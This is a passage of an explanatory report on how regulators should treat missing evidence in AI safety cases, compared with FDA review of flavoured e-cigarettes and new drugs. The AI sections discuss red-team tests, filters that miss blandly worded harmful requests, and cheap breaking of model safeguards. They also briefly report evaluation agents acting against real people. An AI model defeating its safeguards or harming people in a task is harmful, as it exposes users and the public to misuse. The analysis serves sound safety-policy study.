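# Evidence requirements in the regulatory review of AI safety cases

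## What a safety case is and two ways to review one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer or operator writes it, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system may go ahead. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear sites, railways and offshore oil installations. Researchers, governments and companies have more recently adopted them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had added safety cases to its internal checks. In the same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of safety evidence before release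 as one of ten critical gaps in the British framework for AI safety.

A regulator who reviews such a document must decide what to do when a piece of evidence is missing. Under a required-evidence rule, the regulator rejects any application that lacks a specified kind of study, whatever else it contains. Under holistic weighing, no single item is indispensable, and the regulator judges all the evidence and safeguards together. Either method can lead the regulator to approve a product that is not safe enough (a false approval) or to reject one that is safe enough (a false rejection).

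### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, takes its definition from a British defence standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for one particular use and setting. The two definitions differ little. Under both, test results and a checklist of good practices are not enough, because the developer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and explain why the results and practices together show that it is safe.

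An imaginary application makes the parts easier to see. A developer asks a regulator for permission to release an AI assistant which, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer relies on four mitigations, that is, measures that lower a risk:

- refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests;
- output filters, separate programs that read each answer and block the harmful ones;
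- user vetting, which ties each account to a checked identity;
- monitoring, through which staff spot suspicious accounts and close them.

The developer's own staff have tested the filters on a fixed list of harmful requests, but the safety case contains no independent red-team test. In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a system cause harm or to defeat its safeguards. No qualified outsider with separate access to this system has tried to do so.

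The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give an example in which risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. An objective can also be comparative, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Early AI cases may have to use vaguer objectives. The imaginary developer commits to showing that the release keeps the expected harm from novices with biological weapons below a threshold.

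The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Here, users reach the assistant only through the developer's servers, all four mitigations are running, and nobody outside the company has a copy of the model. If the developer retrains the model or drops the vetting, it needs a new case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, though some writers use "argument" for the whole hierarchy of claims. The simplest argument about misuse is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so nothing needs to stop it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses both this and a control argument, in which the developer concedes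 that the model has the capability and relies on measures that contain it. The imaginary developer has conceded the capability, so it can only make a control argument.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical assistant with much the same mitigations. Its top claim, that the assistant does not push risk above the threshold, depends on three others: the assistant could do so only by helping novices along one particular route; risk on that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards and procedures are in place; and they will stay in place. The argument depends most on the second of these, and much of the evidence for it comes from a red team. The developer has to show that the red team's members are on average more competent than the novices they represent, have at least the same resources, and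 are paid for succeeding. They should also have no stake in the company that might make them try less hard.

The same authors put the argument into a formula. For any scenario $A$ (no assistant, an unguarded assistant, a guarded one), the yearly risk is

$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time $t$ that attackers are willing to invest, and $p_A(t)$ the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The assistant's contribution is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards enter the calculation through a single relation:

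$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Suppose an attacker needs $r$ answers and would get $Q$ of them a day from an unguarded model. With safeguards in place, the attacker must spend an extra time $E(r)$ getting past them to reach the same chance of success. If $E(r)$ is long, most attackers give up first. Clymer and colleagues take $E(r)$ from the red team's results. In the imaginary application, no outsider has measured it, so the developer must extrapolate from its own list of requests or ask experts to guess. The guess may be right. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it shows that the missing test would have supplied $E(r)$.

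### What each class of evidence can show

Lee and colleagues sort evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including empirical tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and field data. Five classes of evidence matter most for the imaginary application.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. In a 2026 AISI test of computer intrusion, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's many caveats. The network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result may overstate their ability. Better software around the models or a human steering them could also have raised the scores, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help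 a human attacker. A capability test can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do. For the imaginary developer, it shows that the model has a capability that needs safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well those safeguards work.

Human uplift studies come closer to measuring the harm, because they compare people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind with novices in a physical laboratory. Participants had four hours of training beforehand. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI models became less confident that the models were helpful, while those without them became more confident. The paper offers two explanations for the gap between such results and high benchmark scores, but could not distinguish between them: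 benchmarks may overstate what an untrained novice can get out of a model, and the trial may understate what a better-trained novice could. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done on a computer. It had 10 participants from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific backgrounds, most of whom completed one task each, and groups that small leave wide margins of error. Laboratory trials are also slow, and the models in the laboratory study were already old when its results appeared.

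Red-team tests are the only class here in which someone tries to make the safeguards fail. The developer's fixed list of requests is a much weaker test. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, acknowledges that refusal training works against openly malicious requests but can fail when a user hides the intent. Filters have a similar weakness. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of biology tasks, 46 of which conceal a hazard, found that most refusals came from the providers' filters, in a pattern that suggests they react to alarming wording rather than to the underlying danger. A filter can therefore score well on a list of alarming requests but miss a patient attacker who words the same requests blandly.

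*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and broke two of them for under $300 each, while the other two held. AISI insists that a failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers were capable and had reason to try hard. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, gives a biological-weapons attack on one recent model a 6.2 per cent chance of succeeding in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, which they hardly are, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 47 per cent of the time. How bad that is depends on whether vetting and account closures stop the attacker before the tenth attempt.

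Monitoring after release is one form of longitudinal evidence, which comes from following the same users or systems over time. It can reveal attacks that no tester thought of and show whether filters work as well in use as they did in the laboratory. But before a first release there is nothing to follow, except perhaps an earlier model or a small trial group, and staff count only the misuse they detect. Monitoring protects people only if the developer can act in time. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after a method for defeating all the safeguards became public, which left enough time for a one-month response. They say the approach would probably fail for harms that an attacker can cause quickly.

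Records of how the developer built the system cover such things as the choice of training data and the hazards considered at the design stage. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that writers on AI safety cases neglect these records. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests before release are only one step in showing that it is safe. This seems right, but a record of careful work does not measure how safe the resulting system is. An outsider may also be unable to confirm that the record, or a test report, describes the product. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that nobody outside a laboratory can confirm that the system its inspectors examined is the one the public uses.

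### What a regulator can do about a gap

The regulator in the imaginary case opens the application and finds no independent red-team test. It has five options.

1. Refuse to open the file. Staff compare the submission with a list, see that a required report is absent and send everything back unread. This costs the regulator little and settles nothing about whether the product is safe.
2. Refuse approval. Reviewers read the whole case and reject it because of the missing test. The developer at least learns what else they disliked. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe a loop of this kind, in which a rejected case goes back to its writer with feedback.
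3. Accept an equivalent. The test is then a presumptive requirement: the developer may replace it with comparable evidence or omit it for a stated and accepted reason. A public bounty for anyone who breaks the safeguards might serve as a replacement. A shortage of safe test facilities might serve as a reason, and it does happen. AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts, and resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened security.
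4. Count the gap as added uncertainty. Reviewers replace the developer's estimate of $E(r)$ with a pessimistic one and check whether the risk still falls below the threshold.
5. Approve with conditions. The developer may release to a limited group, must deliver the test by a set date, and loses permission if the results are bad.

Conditions work only while the regulator can enforce them and the developer can withdraw the product. Witnesses told the Commons committee that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026). The imaginary developer keeps its model on its own servers, so it could switch the assistant off, but it could not take back answers users had already received.

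Under any of these options, requiring a study is different from requiring a good result. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism wants both. It wants developers, before releasing a model, to test how hard it is to remove its safety measures and to publish the results. A developer could meet this demand even by reporting that the measures failed within an hour. The group also wants developers to withhold any new model that fails a common test.

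A study's quality is a separate matter from whether it exists and what it finds. If a rule said only "submit an independent red-team test", the imaginary developer could comply by hiring two contractors for an afternoon. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. A required-evidence rule therefore needs a minimum standard for the study. Someone has to judge whether the study meets that standard, which brings back some of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

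### The case for each method

The argument for a required-evidence rule starts from the applicant's control over what goes into the file. A company that expects a bad red-team result can skip the test, and a reviewer who weighs only the submitted evidence may never learn why the result is missing. If the regulator names the test in advance, the company loses that choice. Some evidence is also hard to replace. The imaginary developer could add three more filters and a thousand pages of design records, and $E(r)$ would remain unmeasured, since none of that material comes from an outsider trying to break in. The two models that FAR.AI broke so cheaply had already been released. A lack of willing testers is also a weaker excuse than it was. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators and promised them access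 to internal models, source code and monitoring systems. Their first assignments, however, concern the models' own conduct and the company's monitoring rather than weapons.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues grant that specific rules are also clearer to outsiders, give developers more legal certainty and allow more consistent enforcement, and that a subjective review might sometimes pass an inadequate case.

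Supporters of holistic weighing reply that the regulator must decide whether the risk is below the threshold, and a missing study sometimes doesn't affect that decision. Suppose the imaginary developer offered its assistant only to forty vetted vaccine laboratories, with staff reading every exchange. The risk might then be acceptable even under a pessimistic guess at $E(r)$. Under a strict rule, the regulator would reject the application anyway, and the laboratories would lose a useful tool with no gain in safety. OpenAI describes its own reviews similarly, saying that it relies on several layers of protection and asks at each stage whether the combination is sufficient.

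Tests named in rules also go out of date, and quickly in AI. Refusal rates are a common measure of safety, yet Anthropic, another leading developer, argued in November 2026 that they and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. If so, a law that had made those tests compulsory would now require a poor measure of safety. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), from a research centre on AI governance, calls the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective policies and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Buhl, Sett and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, mainly because the field changes fast and developers have the expertise, though they would allow specific rules where a risk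 is well understood. They also argue that a developer that has satisfied every item on an official list has little reason to improve its safety practices further.

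## E-cigarettes: applications refused for lacking a study type

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied something close to a required-evidence rule on a very large scale. In summer 2021 its staff began refusing applications for flavoured e-cigarettes that did not include at least one of two kinds of study. They did not read the makers' plans for keeping the products away from children, which were the main mitigations offered. Manufacturers sued, the federal appeals courts disagreed with one another, and the Supreme Court ruled on the dispute in 2025. A year later the FDA approved its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, this time because of a mitigation.

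### The public-health test

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 bars the sale of new tobacco products in the United States without the FDA's permission, and the FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016. The FDA must refuse permission unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It must judge this for the whole population, considering how likely existing tobacco users are to stop and how likely other people are to start (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*, 2025).

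E-cigarettes might lead some people, mostly adults, to stop smoking and others, mostly young, to start vaping. Limited tests found much lower levels of toxins in some e-cigarettes than in ordinary cigarettes, so a smoker who switches completely probably benefits. A teenager who would never have smoked gains nothing from vaping and may become addicted to nicotine. By 2015 more American high-school students used e-cigarettes than cigarettes, and in several surveys young people reported heavy use of sweet flavours.

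The Act does not require every applicant to carry out a particular study. The FDA may rely on "well-controlled investigations" where appropriate, or on other "valid scientific evidence" that it considers sufficient. This gives it more latitude than it has with new medicines.

The FDA chose to compare each flavoured product with a tobacco-flavoured one from the same company. Few young people want a tobacco flavour, but smokers do switch to it, so the FDA wanted to know what mango or menthol would add. A simplified version of the comparison is

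$$\text{net gain} = b\,(S_f - S_t) - h\,(Y_f - Y_t)$$

where $S_f$ and $S_t$ are the numbers of smokers who would switch to the flavoured and the tobacco-flavoured product, $Y_f$ and $Y_t$ are the numbers of young people who would start on each, $b$ is the health benefit of one switch and $h$ the harm of one young person starting. The FDA looks at other things too, such as toxicity and the potential for addiction, but these terms explain most of the dispute. It was already convinced that $Y_f$ is well above $Y_t$. An applicant could answer by showing that $S_f$ exceeds $S_t$ by enough to compensate, or by bringing $Y_f$ down.

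Two kinds of study measure the difference between $S_f$ and $S_t$ directly. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign smokers to one of the two products and count how many have given up cigarettes some months later. In a longitudinal cohort study, they follow smokers who chose their own product. The cohort study is weaker because smokers who choose mango may already differ from those who choose tobacco. A cross-sectional survey is weaker still because researchers question people only once, and a former smoker who vapes mango may have quit cigarettes before trying it.

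### The memos of summer 2021

Makers of e-cigarettes already on sale had to apply to the FDA by 9 September 2020, and they applied for more than 6 million products. The FDA had promised to hold off enforcement for a year while it reviewed the applications, but most were still waiting as that year ran out. Filter's *Documents Shed New Light on the FDA's Vape Authorization Plans* reports that at the end of June 2021, members of Congress sharply questioned the FDA's acting commissioner about the agency's failure to deal with youth vaping. Just over a week later, the agency's tobacco centre had a new plan.

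The FDA's science office set out the plan in an internal memo of 9 July 2021, *ENDS Containing Non-Tobacco Flavored E-Liquid* (ENDS, or electronic nicotine delivery systems, is the FDA's term for e-cigarettes). The office told reviewers that an application with neither a randomised trial nor a cohort study had a "fatal flaw" and would probably be denied. Reviewers were to check only whether the application contained such a study, not how good the study was. An application with a badly designed trial would therefore have passed this screening, while one with excellent evidence of another kind would have failed. To clear the backlog quickly, the office began with the twelve companies that had the most products waiting, which together accounted for 85 per cent of all pending applications.

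The office planned to write to the remaining companies to ask whether they had a qualifying study and where in the file it was, but dropped the plan on 28 July. According to the FDA's *Addendum to Approach to PMTAs for Non-Tobacco Flavored ENDS* (2021), the letters would have burdened companies, which would have had to reply, and staff, who would have had to read whatever the companies added. The addendum ranks more than 150 companies for review without a letter. The list includes Triton Distribution, Vapetasia and NicQuid, the companies behind the two most important court rulings.

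On 17 August the FDA replaced the July memo and said it would also accept other studies if they could "reliably and robustly assess behavior change" over time and compared users of flavoured products with users of tobacco-flavoured ones. This formally changed a required-evidence rule into a presumptive requirement, since an applicant could now offer an equivalent. The American College of Physicians' *Joint letter to FDA* (2026) quotes a model review, published by the FDA, which likewise states that other types of evidence "could be adequate" and that reviewers would consider them case by case.

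The change helped few applicants. The substitute had to measure the same difference as a trial or a cohort study, over time and by flavour, and companies with neither study rarely had other evidence that did. In its technical review for one group of denials, the FDA acknowledged that the files contained other evidence of benefit to adults but found it insufficient. In a note since attached to both July memos, the FDA says that "fatal flaw review" oversimplifies how its staff worked. But in 2023, judges on the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, criticised a "check-box" form on which reviewers recorded only whether a file contained one of the two studies.

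The FDA then denied applications in bulk. Yagi, Lushniak and Miller (2023), in *Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health*, put the first series of denials at about 55,000 flavoured products, all before the FDA had authorised any e-cigarette. By August 2026 the total had passed 1.2 million products, while the FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarettes of any flavour, according to figures in the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). A few companies had applied for enormous numbers of products, so these counts are a poor guide to how many separate judgements the FDA made or how good the applications were.

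### Unread plans and late notice

Triton and Vapetasia make liquids for refillable e-cigarettes, in flavours such as "Iced Pineapple Express". The FDA denied their applications in September 2021 because it found no strong evidence that these flavours helped adult smokers more than a tobacco flavour would. Both companies had also submitted marketing plans describing how they would restrict young people's access, but the FDA decided not to review them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025), the FDA explained that no marketing plan it had reviewed so far had overcome the known risks of flavoured products.

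A marketing plan aims to reduce $Y_f$. If a plan could bring $Y_f$ down to $Y_t$, the second half of the formula would be zero, and the flavoured product would only have to benefit smokers as much as a tobacco-flavoured one. The applicant would then have much less need for a comparative trial. So the FDA could safely leave the plans unread only if it knew that none of them would reduce youth use by much. It had some reason to think so, because young people had kept getting flavoured products despite earlier sales restrictions, and a plan that repeated those restrictions deserved little credit. But the FDA could not know whether a plan repeated them without reading it.

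The applicants also complained that they had learned of the standard too late. Before the 2020 deadline, the FDA had said in guidance and a proposed rule that it did not expect companies to conduct long-term studies. It repeated this at a public event on 11 June 2021, less than a month before the July memo, according to an industry article in Tobacco Business. By July the FDA had held the applications for at least ten months and decisions were two months away, which left too little time for any company to design a study, recruit smokers and follow them. The FDA had also called marketing plans "critical". Another manufacturer protested in its Supreme Court petition, *Avail Vapor LLC v. US Food and Drug Administration*, that it had followed the FDA's instructions closely and then lost under an unannounced standard.

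The complaint is strong, but it leaves out that the FDA had said in the same documents that it would base its decisions on valid scientific evidence, including comparisons with other products in the same category. A company that filed for hundreds of sweet flavours without any good data on whether they helped smokers was taking a risk even under the reading of the guidance most favourable to it. The letter that the FDA decided not to send would still have been useful to such a company.

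Some people who wanted strict regulation also disliked the standard, for a different reason. *FDA's recent press release raises 3 issues* (2021), written from a tobacco-control perspective, contends that randomised trials are the wrong way to judge whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit, because an e-cigarette is a consumer product. Trial participants are given a product and know that researchers are watching, whereas ordinary buyers choose their own and may keep smoking too. A good trial result could therefore overstate the benefit once the product is on sale. If that is right, reviewers should not have treated a trial as enough for approval, let alone looked only for a trial.

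### What the courts decided

The manufacturers sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general American law on how agencies make decisions. Under the Act, courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, which in this dispute meant decisions that the FDA had reasoned badly or had reached after changing its position without explanation. Judges do not consider whether they would have chosen the same policy.

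In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled for a manufacturer in *Bidi Vapor v. FDA*. It held that the FDA had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem when it refused to look at marketing plans that it had itself called critical. Five other circuits sided with the FDA. In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit ruled for Triton and Vapetasia, observing that "law is not a nose-counting exercise", as the National Law Review reports. The judges accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo": it had issued instructions, watched companies follow them and then imposed different requirements. They found unexplained changes on four matters:

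- whether applicants needed trials or cohort studies;
- whether they had to compare sweet flavours with tobacco flavours;
- whether refillable products would get different treatment from those with cartridges;
- whether marketing plans mattered.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling on 2 April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (Wages and White Lion is Triton's legal name). Justice Samuel Alito wrote the opinion. A court has to ask whether the agency changed course and, if so, whether it gave satisfactory reasons. The justices concluded that the denials were consistent enough with the earlier guidance on studies, flavour comparisons and device types, so there was no improper change to explain.

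The Congressional Research Service sets out the reasoning on each. The FDA had never promised to accept weak evidence. It had recommended that applicants without trials or cohort studies submit other rigorous evidence, and it denied these applications because they lacked that too. It had given no precise instructions about comparing flavours, but the 2009 Act does not require it to give them, and it may develop its standard by deciding individual applications. The FDA had plainly emphasised cartridge products in its guidance, but it had never offered the others a safe harbour.

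Roll Call quotes Alito admitting that companies "may have come away with the impression" that the FDA would be less demanding, but for the Court a mistaken impression was not enough. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) that companies also could not rely on a belief about how the FDA would use its enforcement discretion. This is an undemanding standard of fair notice, because an agency can describe the evidence it wants in general terms and settle the details when it rejects applications, provided it does not contradict what it said before.

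The FDA did not ask the Supreme Court to overturn the finding that it should have read the marketing plans. It disputed only the consequence of that mistake. Under the harmless-error rule, a court may leave a decision in place if the agency's mistake made no difference. The Fifth Circuit had held that this rule could apply only where the agency would be legally bound to reach the same result anyway. The justices considered that too narrow, since a mistake is also harmless when it clearly had no bearing on the outcome. But they added that when an agency has relied on a bad reason, a court should generally send the decision back, even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will decide the same way again. They told the Fifth Circuit to apply these principles to the unread plans. The ruling therefore does not permit agencies to ignore mitigations.

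The Court also declined to decide whether the FDA should have adopted its standard through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites objections and responds to them before the rule takes effect. That question returned to the Fifth Circuit in a case involving NicQuid, another maker of flavoured liquids. The FDA took more care in denying NicQuid's application in May 2024 than it had with its denials in 2021. It explained that NicQuid's surveys did not cover the products in the application or separate the results by flavour. It also considered the company's proposed sales restrictions and rejected them as inadequate and not new.

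The Fifth Circuit nevertheless set the denial aside on 19 August 2026, along with those in six related cases. The companies had dropped their claims about fruit, candy and dessert flavours after the Supreme Court's ruling, so only menthol, tobacco-flavoured and nicotine-free products remained. The judges accepted that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position. But they objected that its demand for comparative evidence had become a binding rule for every present and future applicant, and that the FDA had adopted the rule in internal memos without consulting anyone. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, whether a standard is binding depends mainly on whether it imposes obligations and whether it leaves officials real discretion. The court told the FDA to rethink the rule, adopt it again after public consultation, or find some other lawful procedure.

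This holding is about procedure. As the law firm Keller and Heckman points out in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*, the case was not about whether the FDA may consider comparative evidence at all. Part of the reasoning looks weak, because the judges treated the tiny share of approvals as a sign of a de facto ban, though the share would be just as small if nearly all the applications were poor. In *VDX Distro v. FDA* the same year, the court had described the comparative standard as flexible, saying companies could conceivably satisfy it in several ways. The internal memos are better evidence. According to the applicants, two from October 2022 required staff to deny any application without a comparative study.

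*NicQuid* may affect manufacturers well beyond the three states of the Fifth Circuit. In a companion case in 2025, the Supreme Court allowed retailers, as well as the manufacturer, to challenge a denial. NicQuid is based outside the circuit but filed jointly with a Texas shop, and the Fifth Circuit held that one local petitioner was enough for it to hear the case. Other manufacturers can presumably do the same. An agency that wants a firm evidence rule now has good reason to consult the public on it before the first application arrives, regardless of what the Supreme Court allowed in 2025.

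### The fruit flavours of 2026

While *NicQuid* was pending, the FDA relaxed its policy. Its March 2026 draft guidance, *Flavored Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) Premarket Applications*, includes a "graduated risk-proportionate evaluation", a phrase that implies flavours with less appeal to young people would need less evidence of benefit to adults. The guidance also has a section on technology that stops anyone but the registered user from operating a device. Chaffee, Green and colleagues (2026), in *FDA should drop its draft guidance*, urged the agency to withdraw it and called the benefits to adults theoretical.

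On 5 May the FDA (2026) authorised four products from Glas: two menthols, a mango and a blueberry. To use one, the buyer must prove their age and identity with a government document and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working away from the phone, and an app runs random biometric checks on the user. Glas showed that most adults could complete the age check and that young people could not. The FDA described effective age-gating as an additional way for a flavoured product to meet the public-health standard. As conditions of the authorisation, Glas must aim its advertising at adults of 21 and over, measure how well its youth protections work, and report the results.

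An FDA memo released in June showed how much the mitigation had mattered. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that smokers who tried Glas products in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but that the study found no statistically significant difference between the two fruit flavours and tobacco flavour. Under its 2021 approach, the FDA would probably have refused the application because of that result. This time it reasoned that Glas "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit", because young people were unlikely to use the products. In the formula's terms, the FDA accepted that the lock had brought $Y_f$ close to $Y_t$, so it no longer required $S_f$ to be larger than $S_t$.

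That reasoning is sound if the lock works, but there is little evidence that it does. Glas tested whether people could get through the age check, which reveals little about what teenagers will do with the product after it has been on sale for a year. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *FDA's Authorization of Fruit-Flavored Glas E-Cigarettes Is Big Step Backward* (2026), quotes draft guidance from two months earlier in which the FDA acknowledged a "current lack of real world experience" with such devices. An adult can also unlock one and hand it to a teenager, who can use it until the next biometric check. The FDA can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if youth use rises noticeably.

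The decision may not have rested on science alone. CBS News, in *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA in major shift under Trump*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had pressed the FDA's commissioner to approve flavoured products. Flexible review leaves more room for such pressure than a fixed rule does, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell when officials have yielded to it.

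### Whether the rule was a good one

None of the court rulings settles whether demanding comparative studies was good policy. The useful evidence on that question is what happened to young people, smokers and the market.

Youth vaping has fallen considerably. The FDA cited as many as 2.55 million young users in 2022, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids put the number of middle-school and high-school users at just over 1.4 million in 2026. CBS News reports that teenage vaping is at a ten-year low and that the wider crackdown, which included the denials, gets some of the credit. It is hard to say how much the denials contributed, because youth use peaked in 2019, two years before the FDA began refusing flavoured products in bulk, and in between, the government raised the legal age for buying tobacco and introduced the first federal restrictions on flavours. The FDA also noted that the decline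 coincided with increased enforcement, without which the evidence rule might have done very little.

The illicit market shows this limit most clearly. When the FDA cracked down on sweet cartridges in 2020, many young people switched to disposable e-cigarettes such as Elf Bar, which came in the same flavours. The FDA itself said this shift offset much of the gain. In a bulletin after the first denials, it said it had sent 170 warning letters since January 2021 to firms that had together listed more than 17 million products with it and had applied for none of them. That is over twice the number of products in the applications, though a firm may list a product without selling it.

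Survey figures from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also support this. Nearly 90 per cent of young users report using flavoured products, and 63 per cent use fruit flavours. Before May 2026 the FDA had not authorised any fruit-flavoured e-cigarette, so the fruit products these young people used were sold without its permission, except perhaps for a few that a court had allowed to stay on sale during an appeal. The rule stopped companies that applied and complied with a refusal, but a company that never applied could keep selling mango disposables until enforcement officers stopped it, and had no reason to pay for a trial.

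It is harder to tell how much the refusals hurt smokers, because nobody ran the missing studies. More than 25 million Americans still smoke. If a flavour persuaded 1% of them to switch who would not have switched to a tobacco flavour, it would help 250,000 people. Nobody knows whether the million or more products the FDA refused included such flavours. The companies that did compare flavours got mixed results. Juul and NJOY showed that their menthol products helped adults more than tobacco flavour did, while Glas could not show this for mango and blueberry, though its study may have been too small or too short to detect a difference. Some of the refused products could therefore well have passed. The comparison was worth asking for, because results varied between products and nobody could have predicted them from the label.

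The burden also fell more heavily on small shops that mix their own liquids than on large manufacturers, because the shops usually can't afford a long study. Most of the authorised products come from large manufacturers.

The demand for a comparison was reasonable, but the FDA handled it badly. It could have told companies before September 2020 that it expected evidence on switching, by flavour and over time. It could also have read the marketing plans. Because it didn't, its reviewers would have missed a lock like Glas's if any company had proposed one in 2020. Reading the plans was feasible despite the usual defence that 6 million products were too many to study one at a time. A company can write one plan for its whole range, and the July lists contained a few hundred companies. A small team could have sorted through the plans in a few weeks, set aside those that repeated measures already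 known to fail, and properly reviewed the rest.

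## New medicines: the controlled-trial requirement

American law gives the FDA much less discretion over medicines than over e-cigarettes. Since 1962 the statute has required companies to show through controlled studies that a new drug works, and the FDA must refuse an application without them. The FDA later explained this required-evidence rule in detailed regulations. Several proposals for approving AI models before release are modeled on drug regulation. But the rule is less rigid than its reputation. For decades the FDA expected two successful trials. It now approves most new drugs on the basis of one, and in February 2026 its leaders announced that one would be the default.

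### What the 1962 law asks for

Before 1962 a company only had to show that a drug was safe, and its application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Although thalidomide was a failure of safety, the amendments also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The FDA must refuse a drug when the company has no "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The statute defines this as "adequate and well controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims (quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc*, 1973). Congress chose the word "substantial" instead of "preponderance",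 which set a fairly lenient standard for how strongly the evidence must favour the drug, but the definition strictly limits what kind of evidence counts.

The FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the regulation that fills in the definition, also gives the reason for it. Patients may improve because the disease was passing anyway or because they expect to improve, and a hopeful doctor may see progress where there is none. To separate the drug's effect from these influences, a study must have:

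- a stated objective and a plan for analysing the results;
- a control, meaning a comparison that lets researchers measure the drug's effect;
- a way of choosing patients that ensures they have the disease;
- a fair way of assigning them to groups, ordinarily at random;
- precautions against bias, such as hiding who is getting the drug;
- well-defined and reliable measures of how patients respond;
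- an adequate analysis of the results.

Researchers may compare the drug with a placebo, another dose of the same drug, no treatment or an established treatment. They may also compare it with records of earlier patients, known as a historical control, but the FDA usually reserves this for special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality and drugs whose effect is obvious, like general anaesthetics.

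These features are required by default, but a company can ask the FDA to waive any of them for a particular study if it explains why the feature doesn't suit the study and what it did instead. The requirement for some kind of controlled study is firmer, as the courts confirmed in a case involving a shingles drug.

### Refusing without a hearing

The 1962 law also covered some 4,000 drugs already on sale, which the FDA had cleared on safety alone. Expert panels examined about 16,500 claims companies made for these drugs and found no substantial evidence for 70 per cent of them. They found only 434 drugs effective for all their claimed uses. Companies had a right to a hearing before the FDA withdrew an approval, and thousands of hearings could have occupied the agency for decades. The FDA therefore refused a hearing to any company whose evidence plainly included no adequate and well-controlled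 study.

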